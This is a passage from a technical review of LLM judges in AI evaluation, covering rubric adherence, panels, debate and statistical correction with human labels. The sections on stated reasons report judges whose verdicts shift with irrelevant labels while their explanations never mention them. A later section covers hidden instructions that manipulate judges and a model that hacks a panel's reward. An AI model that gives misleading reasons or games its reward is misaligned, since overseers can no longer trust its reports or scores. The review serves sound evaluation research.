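Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. The figures probably overstate this, because the prompt told the judge to weight the criteria separately for each task. A judge that gives most weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry is following the prompt, but a regression with one set of weights for all questions leaves some of the resulting variation in verdicts unexplained.

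The program recorded unreadable scores as ties, which is another source of error. This affected 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores but between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the set-up. GPT-4o-mini's 26.2% is therefore more trustworthy than DeepSeek's 90.5%, some of which may come from parsing failures. All the judges are also old models by now.

A high R² would be weak evidence that the criteria produced the verdict. A judge that prefers the longer answer and then gives it better marks on all five criteria would also have an R² of 1. The judges' criterion scores did move together, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because the models compared ranged from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and a much better model tends to win on every criterion.

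When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They see this as false stability that hides the underlying noise. But averaging over hundreds of questions also legitimately cancels random errors, so a ranking can follow the rubric fairly well even when single verdicts do not. The ranking result therefore doesn't help someone who disputes a single verdict. If a program adds up the points, as in HealthBench, there is no gap between the criteria and the total, and the only remaining doubt is about the verdict on each item.

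### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what led to the verdict. Researchers test this by adding a cue that should make no difference, such as a false label, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. Gemini's choices also moved by 22 points towards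 stories labelled as written by a person instead of a language model.

No explanation mentioned a label in any condition. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

The rate of mentions covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, which can leave out the label without being misleading. Zero mentions therefore proves little when the shift is only 4 points. It is strong evidence against GPT-4o's explanations, because a 30-point shift means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed with the labels. The prompt did encourage the judges to talk about quality, by telling them to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better.

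Marioriyad and colleagues extended the test to six judges in 2026, in the study of author labels described earlier. The average shift was 18 points on factual explanations and 23 on stories, but the judges mentioned the label in only 10% and 2% of their reasons. Some judges mentioned labels much more often than others. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's education in 76% of its reasons on factual texts. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46%, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Whether a judge mentions a cue is therefore poor evidence of whether the cue affected its verdict. Judges also sometimes state bad reasons openly. Ye and colleagues found that they openly favoured answers with references, even fake ones.

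*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) varied the conditions under which judges gave their reasons. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiment, the same language model wrote both summaries in each pair. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Depending on the condition, the judges saw no labels, true labels, swapped labels, or meaningless badges. In another condition, they gave a verdict with swapped labels and were then shown the true ones.

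The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked directly for a verdict and an explanation, and the second listed four criteria to consider. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It locked those notes before allowing scores and a verdict based on them.

These are the results for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, as verdicts for summary 1, for summary 2, and ties:

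| Prompt | No labels | Summary 1 labelled "LLM", summary 2 labelled as older software |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| Four criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 |
| Evidence first | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 |

The list of criteria made ties more common, but it didn't stop the labels from influencing the judge, and it increased the effect of some cues. Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary under the direct prompt, 9% to 14% under the criteria prompt, and at most 2% under the evidence-first prompt. Revealing the true labels after a verdict changed 76% to 85% of verdicts under the direct and criteria prompts and 5% to 22% under the evidence-first prompt.

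The effect of the labels is less clear. When the researchers swapped them, Gemma still chose summary 1 in 800 of 1,000 cases under the direct prompt, so a simple preference for text labelled "LLM" can't account for its choices. The study's measurements of the explanations are also weaker than those of the verdicts. It scored whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. The highest average score was about 0.43, whereas unaffected explanations would average around 0.5, since each could fall on either side.

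Writing down the evidence first is still an easy and promising precaution. The main open question is whether it makes judges better or only more cautious, since nearly all the pairs deserved a tie and a judge that always declares a tie would do very well on them. An operator should therefore also try the method on pairs with a clear winner. The study also covers only summaries and gives no margins of error.

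### What a person can contest

A reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict, because people can check it against the text. Suppose the judge writes that answer Y names no alternative to ibuprofen. If Y does mention paracetamol, the verdict on that item is wrong, whatever produced it. If Y names no alternative, it should lose those two points even if something else led to the verdict. An appeal court likewise reviews a trial judge's stated grounds and doesn't need to uncover private motives.

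This reply is sound for specific claims, which is a strong argument for narrow rubric items and for quotations as evidence. It is much weaker for a reason such as "clearer and more engaging", which nobody can check against the text. It also fails when a judge applies a true reason unevenly. A judge might correctly criticise a cliché in a story labelled 1950 and overlook the same cliché in one labelled 2025. Checking the criticism against the text would only confirm that it is accurate. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the two cases or swap the labels and run the judge again, which a person who receives a single verdict usually can't do.

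A published rubric lets people contest the standard as well as the verdict. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench criteria and were unrelated to Japan. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. In a case of chest pain, the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers, so an answer that gave Japan's number, 119, scored 0.51. It scored 0.84 under the corrected rubric. The judge's reasons for the first score could have been honest, because the fault lay in the criterion. Correcting the rubrics barely changed the overall ranking of models, so the leaderboard would not have revealed these errors.

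Some disputes will have no clear answer even when everything is published. Physicians split on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded students' work often agreed more on the total score than on individual criteria, because differences on the criteria partly cancel out. Verdicts on individual criteria are the easiest part of a score to challenge, but also the part on which competent graders disagree most. An operator who invites such challenges has to settle beforehand who will decide them, and whether a defensible verdict stands when another grader would have reached a different one.

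## Panels of judges and debate between them

When competent graders disagree, one remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, it is right 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

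But if the three judges always get the same pairs wrong, the second and third votes only repeat the first, and the majority is right 80% of the time.

### Calculating the effect of shared errors

For the cases in between, Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model. On each pair of answers, a judge has some probability q of being right, and q varies from pair to pair:

q ~ Beta(α, β), with α = ps, β = (1 − p)s and s = 1/ρ − 1.

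Here p is the accuracy of a single judge, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When ρ is near 0, q is close to p on every pair and the votes are practically independent. When ρ is near 1, q is close to either 0 or 1, so the judges are nearly all right or nearly all wrong together. For three judges,

P(majority right) = E[3q²(1 − q) + q³] = 3E[q²] − 2E[q³].

With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429 and α is 0.343. Then

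E[q²] = p(α + 1)/(s + 1) = 0.752,

E[q³] = 0.752 × (α + 2)/(s + 2) = 0.7255,

and the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.7255 = 0.805. The two extra judges add half a percentage point, where independent ones would have added almost ten. Five judges reach 0.807, and even an unlimited number would reach only 0.809.

Yang and colleagues built juries by asking one judge the same question several times at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, the correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. The formula predicted every jury's accuracy to within 0.02, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 or 0.09. High correlations are expected here, because a judge with good test-retest reliability mostly repeats its verdict, which makes asking it again less useful.

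Qwen3-1.7B judged 46.3% of pairs correctly on its own, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. This small gain is doubtful. The single-judge figure matches a separate run at temperature 0.1, so the change in temperature may explain the difference. Voting should also have lowered accuracy, because the single judge was wrong more than half the time.

### Whether different model families make different mistakes

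An operator can also fill the panel with different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4 with three smaller judges from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less.

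Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor performance, and little came from the voting. On the first set, telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel scored only 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on two of the sets, and 0.006 lower on the third. The results support using cheaper judges more than they support using panels.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel, with nine judges from seven model families. On three of the test sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the judges made inferences about short texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The fourth set was RewardBench. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would be worth as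 much as the panel's k votes:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. The accuracies below are percentages, and the fourth column is Kohli's estimate for judges that err independently:

| Test set | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
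| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some items are harder for everyone, and this difficulty, measured by how much the human raters disagreed, explained at most about a third of the shortfall on the three inference sets. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating and correcting for each judge's typical errors, closed no more than 11% of the gap.

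Comparing panels with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panels, because an operator needs labelled items to find out which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An operator without labels may pick a poor judge, and a panel limits how much one poor judge affects the results.

Disagreement within a panel can also show which verdicts to check. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But unanimity does not prove a verdict correct, because the judges were still wrong in 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

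Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

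Two other studies are more favourable to mixing. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured error correlations among models solving reasoning problems. The correlation was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family, and 0.47 across families. By Kohli's formula, four votes would be equivalent to 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent ones, so most of the benefit comes from using different models, even if they belong to the same family. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, found that its two most accurate three-judge panels drew on models from three companies. With only 243 samples, each panel's accuracy is uncertain by almost three points. One of the lower-ranked panels also included GPT-4o, a much older model, which may have reduced its accuracy more than the lack of variety did.

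Choosing judges by their measured errors is safer than choosing them by their makers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied about two effective votes on the three inference sets that Kohli used. They then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that erred differently. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own and the judges they replaced were all in the top six. The gain is small, and finding the right replacements requires labelled items.

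### Opinion fuzzing

Operators can vary the prompt as well as the model. In *Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal from December 2025, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen suggests asking several models each question, in 4 to 20 wordings and with several personas, such as an expert or a sceptic. The operator then studies the spread of the answers as well as their average. In an invented example, one model gives a 65% chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Wider sampling shows that the estimate rises by about 12 percentage points when the question asks whether the target is "achievable". At the prices Gooen lists, 400 short calls cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

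What an average of such samples can remove depends on where the errors come from. A score can be written as

score = true value + shared error + model's error + wording's error + noise.

Suppose, on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation is 5 for errors that vary by model, 6 for errors that vary by wording, and 10 for noise. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(25 + 36 + 100) = 12.7 points. If five models each answer 20 wordings once, the standard deviation of the average falls to √(25/5 + 36/20 + 100/100) = 2.8. But if all five models overrate confident answers by 8 points, the average for a confident answer is still 8 points too high. It also looks more trustworthy than a single score, because repeating the exercise would give nearly the same result.

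Gooen acknowledges this problem, and *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows how large it can be. In that study, judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to real users and compares the outcomes. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes, and 16 votes were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, though a wide spread is still a good reason to distrust it.

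### Letting the judges argue

In a debate, judges read each other's reasons and may revise their verdicts. If only one judge notices an error, it can point the error out to the others, whereas in a vote without debate they would outvote it.

Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate LLMBar items for up to three rounds. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose between the first round and the final verdict, by 31.7 percentage points when GLM-5.1 was paired with Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.3 points when it was paired with Qwen3-4B. Pairs from the same model family and pairs of top judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

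Deliberation is only one possible explanation for the gain. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Counting unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A could also produce a gain. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time but 30% of its first replies are unreadable. If A is the better answer in half the pairs, measured accuracy in the first round is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If all its replies are readable in the next round, accuracy rises to 90% even if the judge has not changed any of its verdicts. These effects can't be separated without the missing logs. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a safer rule, which calculates the majority only from the judges that returned a verdict.

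Debate looks much less useful in better-controlled experiments. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open models decide whether answers to questions with known solutions were correct, with 64,824 verdicts per set-up. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge 89.55%. In the debates, three judges criticised and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, but no debate beat its strongest member working alone. Debates among copies of Phi-4-mini and among copies of Qwen3-4B fell short by 0.69 and 0.77 points, and the best debate between different models by 3.29 points. Parsing problems are unlikely to explain these shortfalls, because the top judges had given readable verdicts more than 99.8% of the time when working alone.

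*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with deliberation. The judges read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over which of two scientific or technological claims was true. Prompts gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one, so the researchers knew beforehand which side would start with the majority. This design keeps accuracy near 50%. In panels of three identical models, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, while a simple majority vote reached 53.8%.

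The judges in these panels tended to follow the majority. Without a consensus requirement, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When consensus was required, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges also gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7%). Similarly, judges readily dropped correct verdicts when Dutta and Moharir challenged them.

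Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The panels varied both the models and their personas, so the experiment can't show which helped. Judges with planted beliefs may also argue differently from ordinary ones. Still, debate makes more sense in a mixed panel than among copies of one model, because judges with different knowledge have more information to exchange.

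Debate can also make verdicts less stable. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a judge with a critic whose prompt encouraged it to disagree. Before the debate, a judge based on Qwen gave the same verdict on 77.2% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places. After one round with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, this fell to 59.4%. Some of the drop may be extra randomness from a longer conversation, since the measure counts every changed verdict, whatever the cause. A "meta-judge", which read several independent verdicts before writing its own, was less affected by answer order and other biases.

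The objections in a published debate may not have affected the verdict, so the operator should be careful about what readers conclude from them. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much disagreement the models expressed, yet their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions were matters of opinion, so keeping the same answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

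### What a panel adds besides accuracy

A panel may be worth using even when it is no more accurate than its best member. If there is only one judge, the company that makes it has much influence over which answers win, and that company's own models may be among the candidates. Verga and colleagues compared judges' scores for different models with human graders' scores on one set of questions. The gaps had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, so the panel favoured or penalised particular models less.

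Whoever picks a panel's members can still influence the result. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family, and it also studied how a panel's make-up changes its decisions. Unless each family gets only one vote, a developer could therefore help its own model by putting two judges from that model's family on a panel of three.

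A panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members share, however they are chosen. If every judge is wrong about a question, they will all mark a correct answer as wrong. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrate stronger ones.

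A panel also makes some kinds of manipulation harder. A company that secretly alters its judge controls only one vote, and that judge's verdicts may start to stand out from the others. Someone who hides an instruction in an answer has to sway two judges out of three. If the judges are fooled independently, voting helps only when the instruction works on each one less than half the time. An instruction that works on each judge 30% of the time wins a majority 21.6% of the time, but one that works 70% of the time wins a majority 78.4% of the time.

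An operator can limit the effect of one manipulated judge by using the median score instead of the average. Suppose three judges would give an answer 4, 5 and 5 points, but a hidden instruction makes the first judge give it 10. The average rises from 4.7 to 6.7, but the median stays at 5.

Training a model against a panel gives it many chances to find a weakness that the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on the average score from four evaluators, including the model itself. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and at first the model solved more mathematics problems. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

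## Correcting judged scores with human labels

If every LLM judge on a panel passes the same bad answers, only an outside check will reveal it. People can provide one, but *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives illustrative prices of $5 for a human verdict and a cent or less for an LLM judge's. An operator with 2,000 answers to grade can therefore have the judge grade all of them and people grade a random 200. The operator can then compare the two sets of verdicts on those 200 to estimate how often the judge errs, and use that estimate to correct the score for all 2,000.

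### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Let θ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that people would pass. Since the judge also passes some bad answers by mistake,

observed rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

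Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 70% of model A's answers and 74% of model B's. The true rates are then 0.50 / 0.70 = 71.4% and 0.54 / 0.70 = 77.1%. The judge understated both rates and reduced the gap between them from 5.7 points to 4. If fewer than two thirds of a model's answers were good, the same judge would overstate the model's pass rate, because it would wrongly pass more bad answers than it wrongly failed good ones. The formula also corrects win rates in pairwise judging, where θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given model.

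### When the judge's error rates differ between models

If the specificity is only 0.70 for model B, perhaps because B is related to the judge or its wrong answers sound more convincing, B's corrected rate is (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 73.3%, and its lead falls from 5.7 points to 1.9. An operator who pools the labels for both models won't notice the difference in specificity. If the pooled specificity is 0.75, the corrected lead is 4 / 0.65 = 6.2 points, which is further from the true lead of 1.9 than the raw lead of 4.

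Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 12B below Qwen.

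In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Operators therefore need labelled answers from each model they compare, even when the judge seems about equally good on both.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

An ordinary confidence interval for the observed rate allows only for the limited number of judged answers. The corrected rate also depends on a sensitivity and a specificity that come from a small labelled sample. For large samples, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

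Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q<sub>0</sub>(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ² q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/m<sub>1</sub> ] / J².

Here p is the observed rate on n answers without human labels, q<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity measured on m<sub>1</sub> good answers, and q<sub>0</sub> is the specificity measured on m<sub>0</sub> bad ones. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

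In an example with model B, the judge has its original specificity of 0.80 and scores 200 labelled answers (154 good and 46 bad) and 1,800 unlabelled ones. The raw interval is 74.0% ± 1.9 points, which excludes the true rate of 77.1%. The corrected interval is 77.1% ± 7.1 points. More than 80% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the labelled sample, so even judging an unlimited number of unlabelled answers would narrow the interval only to ± 6.4 points.

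Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, running 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates. The confidence interval based on raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates where false passes and false failures cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The corrected estimate can still be less precise than one from the human labels alone. If the operator used only the 200 human verdicts, the interval for model B would be ± 5.8 points, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when this formula can improve on human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

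### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels and works for scores as well as pass rates. It starts from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the labelled ones. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ (f<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>m</sub>).

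Here h is the average human score on the labelled answers, f<sub>m</sub> is the judge's average on the same answers, and f<sub>n</sub> is its average on the rest. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method.

Suppose people pass 80% of the labelled answers, while the judge passes 76% of them and 74% of the rest. The labelled answers were apparently a little easier than the others, so the human pass rate should be adjusted down. The basic method lowers it by 2 points, to 78%, while a λ of 0.6 lowers it by 60% of that, to 78.8%. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge's scores are a poor guide to quality, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

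How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of labels:

m<sub>eff</sub> = m / (1 − ρ² (1 − m/N)),

where m is the number of labelled answers and N the total. In the example of model B, ρ² is 0.45, so 200 labels are worth about 336. If the labelled sample happens to reflect the true rates exactly, the results are:

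| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rate | 74.0% | ± 1.9 |
| Human labels alone | 77.1% | ± 5.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 77.1% | ± 7.1 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 77.1% | ± 5.2 |
| PPI++ | 77.1% | ± 4.5 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula when the labelled sample is large and random, unless the judge is perfect. The paper also tests the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using a random tenth of the votes as labels. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the sensitivity and specificity formula and 27 to 30 with PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

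But each comparison had 41 to 49 labels, and that many human votes alone give an interval of at most 26 points by the usual formula. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, and their J on these votes was only 0.14 to 0.46. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about one and a half labels without a judge, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. It is also advisable to have at least 30 labels for each model or group. Even then the gain can be small, since 30 labels and 300 judged answers are worth about 47 human labels alone when ρ² is 0.4.

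### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with a sample of human labels, and then analyse the raw judge scores. Arawjo tested this practice on 860 essays by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four topics (p = 0.47). The average score of six LLM judges agreed fairly well with the raters on 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa = 0.66). But the raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. After a prediction-powered correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

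Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times. The corrected test found a difference between topics in 5% of the draws, which is the expected rate of false alarms. Using only the human-scored essays gave a similar rate, so the reason to add a judge is to detect real differences that the human sample is too small to show.

In simulations with biased judges and five-point scores, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers would consider excellent. A judge with a slight bias and little random error agrees closely with people, but its consistency makes the bias statistically significant.

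### Dividing a budget between labels and judgements

For basic prediction-powered inference, the variance is V<sub>j</sub>/n + V<sub>d</sub>/m. V<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the judge's scores and V<sub>d</sub> the variance of the differences between human and judge. If a human label costs C and a judgement costs c, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

n / m = √( V<sub>j</sub> C / (V<sub>d</sub> c) ).

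*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also proposes a square-root rule for dividing a budget between human labels and judgements. For model B, V<sub>j</sub> is 0.19 and V<sub>d</sub> is 0.12, so at $5 per label and one cent per judgement, the best ratio is about 28 judgements per label. A budget of $1,000 then buys about 190 labels and 5,300 judgements, with roughly 95% of the money spent on labels.

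Random selection is the safer default for choosing which answers people label. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), choosing answers where the judge was unsure raised the variance by 20% compared with random selection when people labelled a quarter of the items, and doubled it when they labelled half. An ideal selection would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but it relied on information that an operator wouldn't have. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) does report large savings from choosing actively between a cheap and an expensive rater, especially when some items are much harder than others. An operator who doesn't select at random has to account for each item's chance of selection.

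Some labels can also be used to improve the judge. With 10,000 labels, *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) got the most precise estimate by using about 10% to train the judge and the rest for the correction. Anything from 5% to 20% worked nearly as well. The two sets must not overlap. A judge tuned on the labelled answers, even through small changes to its prompt, will make fewer mistakes on them than on other answers, so the correction will be too small.

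Most of these correction methods assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. That assumption fails for leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to those leaderboards.

### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

If two models' true pass rates differ by Δ, and the judge's error rates are the same for both, the observed rates differ by J · Δ, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a J of 0.7, a true gap of 5.7 points appears as about 4. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that operators should pick the judge with the highest J. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges the same way on a more familiar scale. Unlike ordinary accuracy,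 F1 or kappa, it doesn't depend on the share of good answers in the test set.

In one example, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable answers, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and its scores would preserve more of a real difference between models.

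However, J does not account for random noise, which matters in another example from Collot and colleagues, where 20% of the answers broke a rule. Judge A caught 25% of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the acceptable answers, while judge B caught 20% and wrongly flagged none. Collot and colleagues call judge B the wrong choice because its J is 0.20, compared with 0.225 for judge A. But judge A flags 7% of all answers and judge B flags 4%, so the standard deviations of a single verdict are √(0.07 × 0.93) = 0.255 and √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196. Dividing J by the standard deviation gives 0.88 for judge A and 1.02 for judge B. Judge A would therefore need about a third more answers to detect the same small difference between models. The squared correlation that Arawjo recommends accounts for this noise but, unlike J, changes with the share of good answers.

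Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Because they drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, about half the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among judges that an operator would seriously consider.

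### Where the correction breaks down

When a judge performs near chance, J is close to zero. Because the formula divides by J, a J of 0.1 turns a one-point error in the observed rate into a ten-point error in the corrected rate. When Fiedler used separate error rates for the two models in biology, the interval for their difference ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave a much narrower interval and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the true lead of 4.8.

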